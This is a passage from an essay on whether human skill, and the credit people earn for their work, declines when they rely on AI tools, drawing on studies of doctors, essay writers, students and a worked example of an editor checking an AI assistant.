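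Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 20 examinations in the last period, so their result is uncertain. The experienced doctors' data are hard to reconcile with a decline as large as the Polish one. The two studies may also have measured different things. The Polish doctors still had the AI on other days, and may have looked less carefully without it because they were used to its help, whereas the Norwegian doctors no longer had it at all. If that explains the difference, the Polish doctors had picked up a bad habit without losing their skill.

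The evidence about generative AI is weaker. Margondai and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 54 people who wrote essays with a language model, with a search engine or unaided. People who used the language model showed the least connectivity between brain regions and felt the least ownership of their essays. In the first session, 83 per cent of them couldn't accurately quote from what they had just written. The sample was small, and Kohrs and colleagues (2026) identify problems with the study's analysis and reporting in a published comment. Feeling that an essay is one's own is also different from deserving credit for it, since someone can feel like the author of a verdict they only accepted. The failure to quote is at least some evidence that the writers gave many of the sentences little thought, although a scientist can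 forget the wording of a paper and still remember the argument.

In 2025, Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 people about 936 occasions on which they had used generative AI at work. People who had more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. The survey relied on self-reports and measured everything at once, so it can't show that confidence caused people to think less. Perhaps people were more confident in the AI when tasks were easy and needed little thought. And if an AI is reliable at a task, thinking less critically about its answers could be a sensible way to save effort.

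Earlier technologies give some reason for optimism. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' skills. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), however, reports that students spent less time on maths problems when they had generative AI and learned less from them. It explains the contrast by saying that a calculator does the arithmetic but leaves the user to decide how to solve the problem, whereas a chatbot can do all the reasoning. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) think people may lose particular skills in this way but probably not their basic cognitive abilities, which even deliberate training hardly changes.

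### Losing a skill that the AI has replaced

If the AI had become part of the Polish doctors' ability, it is hard to see why they would deserve less credit for the adenomas they found with it, even if they really did get worse at working unaided. Credit for a success depends on the abilities that produced it, not on how well the person would have managed without them. On Clark and Chalmers' view, Otto finds the museum through his own memory, even though he would be lost without his notebook.

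The Polish AI is hard to count as part of the doctors' ability, though, because it wasn't reliably available. On days when it was off, they had to rely on their unaided skill, which may have declined, and an excellent extended ability on other days would not make up for an adenoma they missed.

The loss of an unaided skill matters more when people need the same skill to catch the AI's mistakes. Suppose the editor whose assistant is right 90 per cent of the time forgets enough statistics that they reject only 20 per cent of its wrong answers, instead of 40. In every 1,000 manuscripts, they still change 27 right answers to wrong ones but now correct only 20 wrong answers. Their accuracy falls from 91.3 to 89.3 per cent, which is worse than the assistant's own. The assistant is also much less integrated with the rest of their thinking, because Pritchard's account requires that they would notice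 if it went wrong.

How much credit an editor loses depends on which skill they lose. An editor who has forgotten the formula for the effective sample size, but would still notice that an analysis treats ten readings from one patient as independent, loses little credit. An editor who would no longer notice this can't tell when the assistant has missed the flaw, so their success with such manuscripts depends almost entirely on the assistant being right.
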